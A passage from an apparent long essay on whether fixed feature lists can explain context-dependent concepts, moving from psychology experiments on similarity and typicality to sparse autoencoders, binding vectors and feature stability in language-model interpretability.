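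Reweighting features can change which of two things is nearer to a third. Roth and Shoben's sentence about the secretaries' beverage made coffee and tea more typical. They also wrote one about a truck driver who had his beverage with a doughnut. Coffee was the best example in both settings, but *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988) reports that people judged tea a better example than milk for the secretary, and milk a better example than tea for the truck driver. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that coffee scores 1.0 for being hot and 0.9 for going well with doughnuts, tea scores 0.9 and 0.3, and milk scores 0.1 and 0.8. With equal weights of 0.5, tea is 0.35 from coffee and milk is 0.50 from it. If the doughnut changes the weights to 0.2 for being hot and 0.8 for going well with doughnuts, but the scores stay the same, tea is 0.50 from coffee and milk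 is 0.26 from it.

In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky worked out the positions of 16 objects from the mistakes people made when identifying them one by one. He then used these positions to predict how people would sort the same objects in four categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate as long as the attention weights could differ from task to task. This is good evidence for reweighting, because the positions came from a different task and he could not adjust them to fit the new data. But the objects varied along dimensions that are easy to attend to separately, so people had little reason to look for new ones.

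### Forty-nine dimensions for 1,854 objects

In 2020 Martin Hebart and colleagues tried to find a fixed list of features for everyday objects. They showed people pictures of three objects, asked which was the odd one out, and collected 1.46 million answers covering 1,854 objects. Choosing the odd one out means judging the other two to be the most similar pair, so the third object serves as a context. For example, people are likely to pair a violin with a guitar if the third object is a cucumber, but may pair the violin with a cello if that is the third object.

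Their model gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. The similarity of two objects, xᵢ·xⱼ, is the sum of the products of their numbers. The chance that someone picks i and j as the most similar pair, when the third object is k, is

p(i,j) = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ))

Training adjusts the numbers to predict people's choices and penalizes large values, as in a sparse autoencoder. Most of the 49 dimensions that remained were easy to name, including being an animal, being food and being made of metal.

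The model correctly predicted 64.6% of the choices that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because people don't always agree, even a perfect model could reach only about 67.2%, a limit the researchers estimated by giving the same sets of three to many people. With 49 dimensions, the model therefore achieved about 92% of the possible improvement over guessing.

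The model does this without any reweighting. The similarity of the violin and the guitar is the same whatever the third object is, and the cello changes the choice only by offering a better match. If the third object also changes how much each dimension counts, the effect on these choices must be small, because only 2.6 points of accuracy were left to explain. But the experiment was unlikely to reveal large effects, because the researchers drew the three objects mostly at random, and random objects, such as a ladder, a muffin and a seal, seldom make an unusual property important. Nor did participants have a goal or read a story beforehand, as Barsalou's students did. Hebart's result shows that a short fixed list covers similarity between ordinary objects very well when the context is weak, but it provides little evidence about strong contexts.

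### Grey hair, grey clouds and wooden spoons

Reweighting has more trouble with some judgements that look simple. Medin and Shoben asked 46 students which two of three things were most alike, for example white hair, grey hair and black hair. Each student saw a given set of adjectives with only one of three nouns. For hair, 73% chose white and grey and 27% chose grey and black. For clouds, 43% chose white and grey and 57% chose grey and black. For railings, the most common choice was brass and gold (50%), but for coins it was gold and silver (66%). For 13 of the 16 sets of adjectives, changing the noun changed at least one pair's share of the choices by 20 percentage points or more.

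Reweighting can explain the metals. Gold is like brass in colour and like silver in value, and colour matters more for railings while value matters more for coins. The greys are harder to explain because white, grey and black differ mainly along one dimension. If white is at 0, grey at 0.6 and black at 1, then a weight of w puts grey 0.6w from white and 0.4w from black, so grey is closer to black whatever w is. Medin and Shoben think people draw on what they know about causes. Hair goes grey and then white with age, whereas grey and black clouds both mean that a storm may be coming.

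The clouds are a weaker example than they seem, because the percentages imply that only 14 students judged them and split eight to six. The contrast between hair and bears is clearer, since 13 of 17 students (77%) chose grey and black bears as the most similar pair. But the causal explanation, that clouds turn grey before a storm, does not apply to bears. Perhaps grey is closer to black by default and hair is the exception. That would still be an effect of context, and a single dimension with a single weight couldn't produce it.

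One could rescue the fixed list by adding a dimension for signs of ageing, on which white and grey hair would score high and black hair low. But white clouds are not old, so the high score must belong to white hair rather than to the colour white, and the list must then describe combinations as well as single properties. Medin and Shoben object that a theory that can freely add dimensions is unconstrained. They also raise Barsalou's problem of what sets the weights, and think that the answer would provide most of the explanation.

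Their experiment with spoons raises a different difficulty. People rated small spoons as more typical than large ones (7.58 to 5.42). They did the same for metal spoons (7.75 to 4.67), but for wooden spoons they rated large ones as more typical (7.25 to 2.33). If a spoon's typicality were the sum of one score for its size and another for its material, the ratings for small metal and large wooden spoons would add up to the same total as those for large metal and small wooden ones, because each total would include every score once. The actual totals are 15.00 and 7.00.

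Two explanations fit these ratings. Context could reweight smallness, so that it raises a metal spoon's rating and lowers a wooden spoon's. Or the list could include an extra feature, being the usual size for the material, and a single set of weights would then work for all spoons.

A third experiment found that a property can matter more to one concept than to another even if it is equally common in both. At least 20 of 24 people said that straight bananas and straight boomerangs practically never occur. Yet a second group rated a straight banana at 3.79 out of 10 as a banana and a straight boomerang at only 1.14 as a boomerang. A fixed list of features can represent this by giving shape a larger weight for boomerangs. But that weight can't come from counting how often the property occurs, as it could in Rosch and Mervis's account of family resemblance. Medin and Shoben suggest that people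 believe a boomerang returns because of its shape, but have no theory in which a banana's shape is important.

### Learning a new feature

*The development of features in object concepts* (Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut, 1998) argues that people create new features when they need a distinction that their present ones can't express. It illustrates the benefit with the standard XOR problem, in which the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) belong to one category and (0,1) and (1,0) to the other. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the categories, but the problem becomes easy with a third number that is 1 when the first two match and 0 otherwise. The spoon example has much the same structure.

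Some of the evidence they review concerns dimensions that people already had. After long practice at sorting squares by size or brightness, people got better at telling apart squares that differed on the dimension they had used, most of all at the boundary between the categories. So learning can stretch one part of a dimension more than the rest, which Nosofsky's weights can't do. Local stretching could also move grey closer to white or to black, but it wouldn't explain why the word "hair" should have this effect without any practice.

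Their main evidence for new features comes from an experiment by Schyns and Rodet with drawings of imaginary "Martian cells". Every cell in category X contained a particular blob, x, and every cell in category Y contained another, y. Cells in category XY contained both blobs, joined together, and all the cells also had irrelevant blobs. One group learned X, then Y, then XY, while another learned XY first. Both groups then saw new cells in which x and y were separated. People who had learned XY last put these cells in XY. Those who had learned it first put them in X or Y, as if the joined blobs were a single shape that the new cells lacked.

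By the end of training, both groups could classify all three kinds of cell, so both could see x and y and use them. Schyns and colleagues argue that if people had a fixed list of features, the two groups should have seen the joined blobs in the same way, because they had learned the same categories. Other experiments, with rock-like objects, gave similar results. People disagreed about where the parts of an unfamiliar rock began and ended, but after learning to sort the rocks into categories, they tended to outline the parts that defined the categories.

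Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks dispute this in a commentary published with the article. They argue that someone who has just learned about x and y has good reason to understand XY as "both of those", while someone who meets XY first does not, so both groups could have the same features and combine them differently. They compare features to words, since a language can express a distinction that it has no single word for. Schyns and colleagues reply that combinations can't express a difference finer than the pieces being combined. Three straight bars are enough to describe a capital A, but they are clumsy for telling one ellipse from another. Very small pieces, such as the dots in an image, can describe any shape, but a list of them doesn't include what the members of a category have in common, such as being symmetrical.

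Much of the disagreement is about what "new" means. In *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, another commentary, Hummel and Kellman (1998) distinguish three ways a feature might not be derivable from the features people already have. First, it might be impossible to compute from the old features at all, which is absurd for vision, since everything people see comes from the eye. Second, it might be computable, but not as a weighted sum. Neural networks with several layers routinely learn such features, and Hummel and Kellman would find it interesting but "not earth-shattering" if people did too. Third, it might be an abstract property such as squareness, which no list of patterns on the retina defines, because a new pattern could also be a square. They think this is the most interesting possibility, and that nobody has shown how people could learn such a property.

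The Martian cells support only the second kind of newness. The joined shape is easy to compute from x, y and their positions, although a weighted sum that ignored the positions would miss it. Georg Dorffner makes a related point about neural networks, whose input features can stay fixed while their middle units learn features that suit the categories the network has to distinguish. In *Feature development, object concepts, and the scope slip*, Dawson (2002) also argues that a mind with a fixed basic architecture can learn to detect new features. A list of features can therefore be fixed at one level, such as a network's inputs, while the list at another level changes with learning.

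Context can affect which features people notice. Lee Brooks describes experiments in which medical students and experienced doctors looked at photographs of patients with clearly visible signs of disease. Both groups reported 15 to 30% more of the signs when someone suggested the correct diagnosis. Tests with the students showed that they had become more sensitive to the signs, not just more willing to report them. The doctors must already have had features for these signs, so creating new features can't explain why they missed them. Saying that the features had a weight of zero only redescribes what happened.

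### Could a fixed list ever be wrong?

Schyns and colleagues concede that a feature someone lacks and a feature with a weight of zero have exactly the same effect on behaviour. A defender of the fixed list can therefore always say that a "new" feature was there from the start with a weight of zero. They compare this to fitting a curve with as many free parameters as one likes. The comparison is fair, because if 20 drinks are each described by at least 20 numbers, and no drink's description is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights will reproduce any 20 typicality ratings exactly, even random ones. The claim that some fixed list would account for people's judgements is therefore unfalsifiable.

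Feature creation is open to the same complaint. If any surprising judgement can be explained by a feature the person has just invented, the theory doesn't exclude much either. Braisby and Franks call it circular, because features explain how people categorise and categories explain which features they have. Schyns and colleagues answer that many neural networks learn features and categories together, each influencing the other. That makes the idea coherent, but to be testable it has to predict something about particular features. The experiment on learning order tested one such prediction. Schyns and colleagues also propose another test. If people still see the joined blobs as x plus y, a glimpse of the joined shape should help them recognise x faster.

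A particular fixed list of features can be shown to be wrong if researchers commit to it before seeing the judgements it has to explain. Nosofsky took his coordinates from a separate task, and Hebart's team tested their dimensions on choices the model had not seen. If the predictions had been poor, neither could have explained the failure by adding a missing feature afterwards. The example of the greys rules out a list that contains only lightness, but not a longer one.

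A sparse dictionary satisfies this condition better than most feature lists in psychology, because training fixes its features before anyone compares them with human judgements. But if a researcher chooses the weights after seeing the ratings, a dictionary with 100,000 features can almost certainly fit the typicality of 20 drinks in any context. The fit is informative only if the same weights also predict ratings for drinks that were not used to choose them.

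### Predictions for a dictionary

If people's judgements shift because they reweight existing properties, a dictionary trained on a broad sample of text should already contain most of the features it needs. For the truck driver's beverage, the codes for coffee, tea and milk would include information about temperature and what people eat with each drink. A few changes to the weights should then reproduce the new order, and the same changes should work for drinks that weren't used to set them, such as cocoa and lemonade. Adding features learned from text about truck drivers should help little. The sentence should also determine the weights, so that the researcher doesn't have to supply them separately for each context.

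If people create features, the dictionary should mispredict some of their judgements under any weights that also work for new items. These errors should be concentrated in distinctions that people have recently learned to make, and retraining the dictionary with examples of the new category should add columns that reduce them. The experiments on people suggest looking for this pattern after practice with unfamiliar material, since participants acquired new shapes by learning to sort cells and rocks. A language model's own weights normally stay fixed while it processes a prompt, but it may have formed comparable features during training, and a dictionary trained afterwards could include them. A category that first appears in a prompt is harder to capture, because the model can compute something new about the examples from its existing features, and the dictionary may not have a column for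 the result.

Either explanation could hold for the grey examples. The activation for "hair" in "grey hair" can already reflect the adjective, so the dictionary might have an entry for signs of ageing that is active for grey hair and inactive for grey clouds. The codes for white and grey hair would then overlap more than those for white and grey bears, and one fixed set of weights could reproduce the students' choices. If "grey" instead adds the same features to the code for every noun, the weights would have to depend on the noun. For the spoons, a single weighted sum would work only if some entry responded to the combination of size and material.

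## What a fixed dictionary can express when the context changes

### One set of codes, two categories

Suppose a dictionary has four features (portable, valuable, heavy and irreplaceable), and each is either on (1) or off (0) for each of five household objects. Someone wants to know which objects to save from a fire and which to sell at a garage sale. A readout for the fire could weight these features 4, 2, −1 and 3. A readout for the sale could weight them 1, 2, 0 and −4, since few people want to sell what they can't replace. An object's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. The photo album is portable and irreplaceable, so it scores 4 + 3 = 7 for the fire and 1 − 4 = −3 for the sale.

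| Object | Portable | Valuable | Heavy | Irreplaceable | Fire score | Sale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo album | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | −3 |
| Laptop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Toolbox | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Sofa | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Family piano | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

If an object needs at least 5 points to be saved from the fire and at least 1 to be sold, the things to save are the album and the laptop, and the things to sell are the laptop, the sofa and the toolbox. The album is the best example of a thing to save and the worst candidate for the sale, although its code stays the same. Categories and the typicality of their members can therefore change with context even when the list of features is fixed. The weights work like the attention weights in psychologists' models, except that they can be negative.

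This result is weak evidence on its own, because four weights and a cut-off can be chosen to pick out any of the 32 possible selections from these five objects, including senseless ones. A better test is to apply the same weights to a sixth object. A wedding ring is portable, valuable and irreplaceable, so it scores 9 for the fire and −1 for the sale, which is sensible in both cases.

An early demonstration of the idea used word vectors, which are more rigid than activations because each word has the same vector in every sentence. The distance between two vectors gives only one overall measure of similarity. To compare objects on a single property, Grand and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, drew a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "big" and projected the vectors for object names onto it. They did the same for "safe" to "dangerous" and "dumb" to "smart". A dolphin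 and an alligator might be close together on the size line and far apart on the danger line, although neither vector changes. Positions on such lines agreed with people's judgements for a range of categories and properties. But the researchers chose the lines themselves, so the results don't show whether anything in a text could select the right one.

The same method works on a dictionary. If u is the direction of a line and dᵢ is the dictionary's i-th column, the projection of the rebuilt activation onto the line is

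u·x̂ = (u·d₁)z₁ + (u·d₂)z₂ + … + (u·dₘ)zₘ

The projection of the rebuilt activation onto a line is a weighted sum of the code, where each feature's weight is the projection of its dictionary column onto that line. So any weighted sum of the rebuilt activation's entries can also be computed as a weighted sum of the code.

Features in trained dictionaries combine in this way. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features that tend to be active together and found a group in the model Gemma-2-2b that responds to phrases of quantity. One feature is active for all of these phrases, another mainly for "some of" and a third mainly for "all of". The "some of" and "all of" features are both active for "many of", where the first is stronger, and for "almost all of", where the second is stronger. The code can therefore distinguish quantities that have no feature of their own. Such groups were smaller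 and rarer in larger dictionaries, perhaps because these have room for more specific features.

### When the goal reverses a feature's role

So far, a person has supplied a new readout for each goal. A single readout that works in every context must also get the goal from the code. Suppose the dictionary also has features for two goals, holding a door open and carrying things upstairs, and attention has brought the current goal from earlier in the text into the object's activation. Being heavy makes an object better for holding a door open but worse for carrying upstairs. The readout should therefore accept the toolbox only for the door and the photo album only for the stairs.

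No weighted sum of the object's features and the goal's features can achieve this. Such a score is always one number for the object plus one number for the goal. If t is the score needed to pass, the four requirements are:

- toolbox + door > t
- album + stairs > t
- album + door < t
- toolbox + stairs < t

Adding the first two lines gives toolbox + album + door + stairs > 2t. Adding the last two gives toolbox + album + door + stairs < 2t. These two inequalities can't both be true, whatever the weights are and however many features describe the objects.

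This is the XOR problem again. In a weighted sum, a feature for the goal raises or lowers every object's score by the same amount, so it can't change their order. The album ranks above the laptop for the fire and below it for the sale, so one readout can't produce both columns of scores in the table, even with features for the two goals. The problem extends beyond reversals to any change in which members of a category are more typical.

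A weighted sum with a cut-off can pick out 14 of the 16 possible categories based on two yes-or-no properties. It cannot pick out "exactly one of the two" or "both or neither". With four properties, it can pick out only 1,882 of 65,536 categories, or about 3%.

An extra feature for the conjunction solves the problem. Let "heavy" be 1 for the toolbox and 0 for the album, let "door" be 1 for the door and 0 for the stairs, and let c be 1 only when both are 1. The score

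1 − heavy − door + 2c

is 1 for the toolbox with the door and for the album with the stairs, and 0 for the other two combinations.

An SAE's encoder can produce c itself by adding "heavy" and "door", subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero. A readout from the code can therefore succeed where a readout from the activation fails, even if the model never combines the two properties. In that case the encoder has combined them, and successful decoding is only weak evidence of how the model makes the judgement.

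Giving every conjunction its own entry makes the dictionary long. Four object features and two goals have eight conjunctions, but ten thousand object features and a thousand goals have 10 million, which is as many entries as the largest dictionaries usually have. If a hundred different circumstances also matter, such as rain or a sleeping baby, there are a billion. Even if each of the 8 billion activations in Bricken and colleagues' training data had contained exactly one of these billion conjunctions, there would have been only eight examples of each on average, and none of many rare ones. A dictionary also can't contain an entry for a goal that someone invents after training, which is the usual situation with an ad hoc category.

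The list could be much shorter if different goals shared features. Heavy objects are good for holding a door, weighing down a tarpaulin and anchoring a boat, so one feature for "weight is useful here" could replace separate features for the three goals. If each object feature had one conjunction for "useful here" and another for "unwelcome here", 10,000 object features would need only 20,000 conjunctions, however many goals there were. But the usefulness of weight must first be computed from the goal, which is Barsalou's problem of how a goal makes properties relevant. The model's earlier layers can do that computation, so the dictionary doesn't have to.

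### Letting the model combine them

A dictionary describes an activation that earlier layers have already computed. If those layers have computed that a toolbox suits the goal, they could represent this with a direction that means "fits the current goal". One column would then serve for doors, stairs, fires and sales. Its direction and meaning would stay the same, but it would be active for different objects in different contexts, like the direction for "mine" in the Othello model.

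The closest evidence for such a feature comes from *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025). Sharma and colleagues gave the model Llama-70B lists of items and asked it, for example, to find the fruit. Each attention head in the model computes a list of numbers called a query at the current token and another called a key at each earlier token. Multiplying the query by each key determines how much the head draws on that token. In some of these heads, the query at the end of the prompt represented "is this a fruit?", while the keys carried information about each item. When Sharma and colleagues moved the query into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list, the model chose the fruit from that list 86% of the time.

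These heads work like the two readouts for the household objects. For each question, an item's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation, and a new question changes the weights. Since the model multiplies the question by the item instead of adding them, the two-by-two argument doesn't apply. On questions that the model had answered correctly, disabling 79 of these heads cut accuracy to 22.5%, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. But the mechanism has limits, since the transplant worked only about half the time for people's nationalities and 4% of the time for rhymes.

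These results apply when the question comes after the list. When the question came first, moving the query had almost no effect, and Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was marking each item as a match or not while reading it. To test this, they replaced the activations for one item with those from a prompt in which that item was the right answer to a different question, and made sure that no other item carried a mark. They also replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a third question. When they did this in the early and middle layers, the model consistently chose the marked item, even though that item answered neither the original question nor the third one. The mark therefore seems to mean "matches the question" rather than something specific like "is a fruit".

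That is very nearly "fits the current goal", but the researchers replaced all of the item's activations in every layer, so the mark may not be a single direction that one column could represent. Their questions were also about properties an item either has or lacks, whereas deciding what to save from a fire means weighing several properties against one another.

### Binding vectors

Context also determines which things go together. If a text says that the toolbox is for the door and the album is for the spare room, the model has to represent the pairs as well as the four items. A list of conjunctions would need an entry for every possible pair.

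A shorter way is to give both members of a pair the same tag. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found this in models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. Given a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model has to answer "Paris" for Alice and "Bangkok" for Bob. They proposed that the activations for the k-th person e and the k-th country a are simple sums:

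person: f(e) + b(k)

country: g(a) + b′(k)

Here f(e) and g(a) represent the person and the country, and b(k) and b′(k) are binding vectors, which depend only on the pair's number, k. To find Alice's country, the model selects the country whose binding vector corresponds to hers.

If this is right, exchanging the tags on the two countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to one country and subtracted it from the other. The share of answers that agreed with the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the tags on the people as well brought it back to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also carried over between tasks. In a version with three people, tags from a task about coloured shapes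 gave 71% accuracy and tags from one about fruit gave 80%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. The models solved one question-answering task in another way, so the mechanism isn't universal.

Tags greatly reduce the number of features a dictionary needs. A thousand names and 200 countries make 200,000 possible pairs, but 1,200 ordinary features and a handful of tags can represent any of them. The tag for "second pair" is the same direction in every text, though the name and country it is attached to depend on the text.

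The drawback of this saving is that no weighted sum of the tags can check whether two of them match. This is another case of "both or neither", since two first tags match and two second tags match, but one of each doesn't. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads do the check, which makes sense because attention multiplies. A dictionary could therefore have a column for every name, country and tag but no feature for "Alice lives in France".

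Later work supports the general idea but shows it was too simple. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups of bound items. The usual account is that models find the right pair by its position. Retrieval by position worked well at the beginning and end of a list but explained only about 20% of a model's behaviour in the middle. The models also used the word in the question to find its partner, and sometimes used a direct pointer to the answer. A model combining all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the language models' predictions. The two extra mechanisms depend on the particular words involved, so they are less like general-purpose tags.

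In longer texts, each person or thing may have several relations, such as where someone was born and where they live now. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that activations for the places form a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. Moving an activation from one cell towards another changed the models' answers as expected, while moving it in random directions had little effect. With a grid, ten people and ten relations would need 20 index values instead of 100 separate tags.

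A single token can also hold information about two people. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and found that the activations for each character also contained the previous character's trait. The two traits had separate "slots", and the direction for "this character is calm" was almost unrelated to the direction for "the previous character was calm", so a dictionary would need an entry for each. The slots also differed in which traits had similar directions, so the angles between "calm", "patient" and "brave" in one slot are a poor guide to those in the other.

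The model also used the slots differently. It used the previous character's slot to tell who came after whom, but not to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", even though the answer could be decoded from that slot. This may be why many models fail on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which require one token to hold two bindings. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 struggled with these sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not, so not all language models have this limit.

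Li and Webb (2026) help explain why models learn tags. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, they trained small networks from scratch on a similar task. Changing the tags switched the network's answer only 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens, but almost always with larger vocabularies. A network without attention learned tags just as well as a transformer, so the variety of the data mattered more than the network's design. This fits the counting argument, because a network can memorise a few combinations but not millions.

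Binding still solves only part of the problem, because it can record that someone has assigned the toolbox to the door but doesn't provide a way to infer that a toolbox would make a good doorstop.

### Giraffes, elephants and fifty attributes

Everything so far assumes that the model computes with the dictionary's features, but they might instead be regularities in the data. Imagine a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers work out what to draw and summarize it in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty turn those numbers into a picture. An SAE trained on the later layers might well learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because representing each animal with one active feature is sparser than using fifty. But those layers never use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw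 one, even if its training data had no unicorns and the dictionary had no unicorn feature.

In the household example, suppose that the model computes with the four properties but the dictionary has a column for each of the five objects. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the closest the dictionary can get to the wedding ring is 0.57 of the album, 0.57 of the laptop and 0.29 of the piano. This is useless as a description of a ring. But each column still points in a direction made up of the four properties, so a readout can weight it by that object's score in the table. The ring's score for the fire is then 0.57 × 7 + 0.57 × 6 + 0.29 × 4, or about 8.6 instead of 9, and its score for the sale is about −0.6 instead of −1. Someone who only wants to decode categories therefore loses little, but someone who reads the labels to find out how the model works will be badly misled.

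The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives a smaller example. A model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four columns will still learn the four combinations, because each object then activates one feature instead of two. The strength penalty also favours the combinations. If colour and shape are perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for two separate features and √2λ, or about 1.41λ, for one combined feature.

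Defenders can reply that a model which only draws animals is a special case. A language model handles many subjects, usually only one or two at a time, and its dictionary has to cover them all. Suppose there are 2,000 subjects like animals, each with 1,000 kinds of thing that differ in 50 attributes. A dictionary would need 2 million entries to cover every kind, but only 100,000 to cover every attribute. A dictionary of limited size may therefore do better with attributes, even though the sparsity penalty favours kinds. Separate features can also be sparser than combined ones when several of each type are active at once. Three active colours and three active shapes need six separate features but nine combined ones. In its discussion, *activation space interpretability may be doomed* agrees that an SAE should prefer separate features in such cases, but adds that the model need not use the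 sparser description, and that activations from a single layer can't settle which one it uses.

One suggested test is to change a feature and check whether the output changes as expected. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tried this with sentences whose tense, voice, sentiment and subject area they controlled. Most sparse autoencoder (SAE) features responded to only one of these concepts, although each concept was spread over many features. Yet changing a single feature generally affected several concepts. So a feature that detects only one concept may not control that concept independently of the others.

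Another reader argued that a dictionary can be useful even if it breaks concepts down differently from the model, since one may be able to work out the model's own breakdown from the model's later layers. The authors replied that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, which also contain all the information in a form that someone could recombine. The reader answered that it is much harder to tell from neurons which concepts a model represents. Someone who has found "red square" and "red circle" at least knows that the model represents those concepts, and can add up their effects to get the effect of "red".

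A model could also use both animals and attributes. One part of it might look up facts about elephants while another checks whether anything in the room is furry enough to set off an allergy. The activation for an elephant would equal both the elephant direction and the sum of the directions for its fifty attributes, so a code that included both at full strength would rebuild an activation twice as long as the real one. A code that used only animals would make the fur check seem to depend on a thousand species, and one that used only attributes would make the elephant lookup seem to depend on fifty properties. The better description therefore depends on which part of the model is active, and the context can change that from one sentence to the next.

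## Whether dictionary features are stable units

A fixed list of features can serve as a vocabulary for a model's concepts only if there is a single list to find. According to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, such a list should be complete, unique (no different list works equally well) and atomic (no entry breaks down into simpler ones). A sparse autoencoder could fail to produce this list because the model has none or because training doesn't find it.

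### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes describe the same model at different levels of detail. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a format that writes computer data as ordinary letters and digits. In what researchers call feature splitting, a larger dictionary had three narrower features in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for passages that encode ordinary characters.

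In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. A dictionary may have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but sometimes only the second is. Someone who trusted the labels would then conclude that "short" doesn't start with S.

The training objective rewards a dictionary column for "short" that combines the direction for the word with the direction for its initial S. Because "short" never occurs without its S, that single feature can reconstruct the activation as well as two separate features would, with a smaller penalty. The objective favours one "red square" feature over separate features for colour and shape for the same reason.

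Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that, in a dictionary that minimises the usual objective, no feature is active only when some other feature is. This rules out having a "labrador" feature alongside a "dog" feature, since every labrador is a dog. The dictionary can instead have a separate feature for each breed, or a "dog" feature that is active only for dogs of no listed breed, which is called absorption. Either way, it lacks a general "dog" feature even if the model has one.

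Dorrell checked the rule on an SAE for the small language model GPT-2. Among 3,700 features, no pair broke it on web text like that used in training, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One feature that was active for islands and beaches in web text was active for nested indentation in code, so its label was no longer accurate even though its column in the dictionary kept the same direction.

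First letters are a good test of both effects because the correct answer is always known. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues counted how many features a readout needed to tell whether a word started with a given letter. Adding a second feature made little difference for N but helped a lot for L, which suggests that the feature for L had split. Absorption was more common in dictionaries with more entries and sparser codes.

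It can also be partial. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe a soft form in SAEs trained on images, where a general feature such as "tennis" gets weaker as a specific one such as "tennis racket" gets stronger. They found that both the soft and the complete form damage the hierarchies in these dictionaries.

If familiar birds such as robins are the most likely to have their own features, they are also the most likely to weaken or turn off the "bird" feature. Ranking birds by the strength of that feature could then put robins near the bottom, even though people rate them as highly typical birds. A readout could correct this by also giving weight to the "robin" feature, but whoever builds it has to find out which features have absorbed "bird".

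### Two training runs, two lists

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most 46 degrees) in both the encoder and the dictionary.

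SAEs trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a vague description about characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might have missed the country-name feature.

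The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was also higher for SAEs that penalise feature strength than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies that used this penalty with smaller dictionaries had reported more than 90% overlap for GPT-2. The features that were active most often tended to appear in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, although there were many exceptions.

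Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. They copied features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. The error fell when a new feature supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose when the feature duplicated information already there. They found many features of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the larger ones partly repeated them in a different form.

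To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the columns of the first one's dictionary, treating each column as an activation. The column for Einstein came out as a sum of directions that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The column can therefore be rebuilt from those parts, though the model doesn't necessarily do so. Comparing codes can also miss similarities between concepts. If Einstein and Marie Curie each have their own feature, their codes may have nothing in common, even if both columns contain the "scientist" direction. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

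### Comparisons with random dictionaries

It is hard to tell whether an SAE has found a model's true features when those features are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, but the other three kinds of SAE found almost none. One of these found only three directions, although its reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some directions were much more common than others, as is usual in real data, TopK found 43% and the others found 7 to 9%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common.

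They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE close to random values. In one version, the dictionary's columns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points throughout training. This version did almost as well as ordinary SAEs. The descriptions of its features predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for ordinary SAEs, and its reconstructions accounted for 79% of the variation, compared with 85%. It was at least as good for editing single facts, such as which country a city is in.

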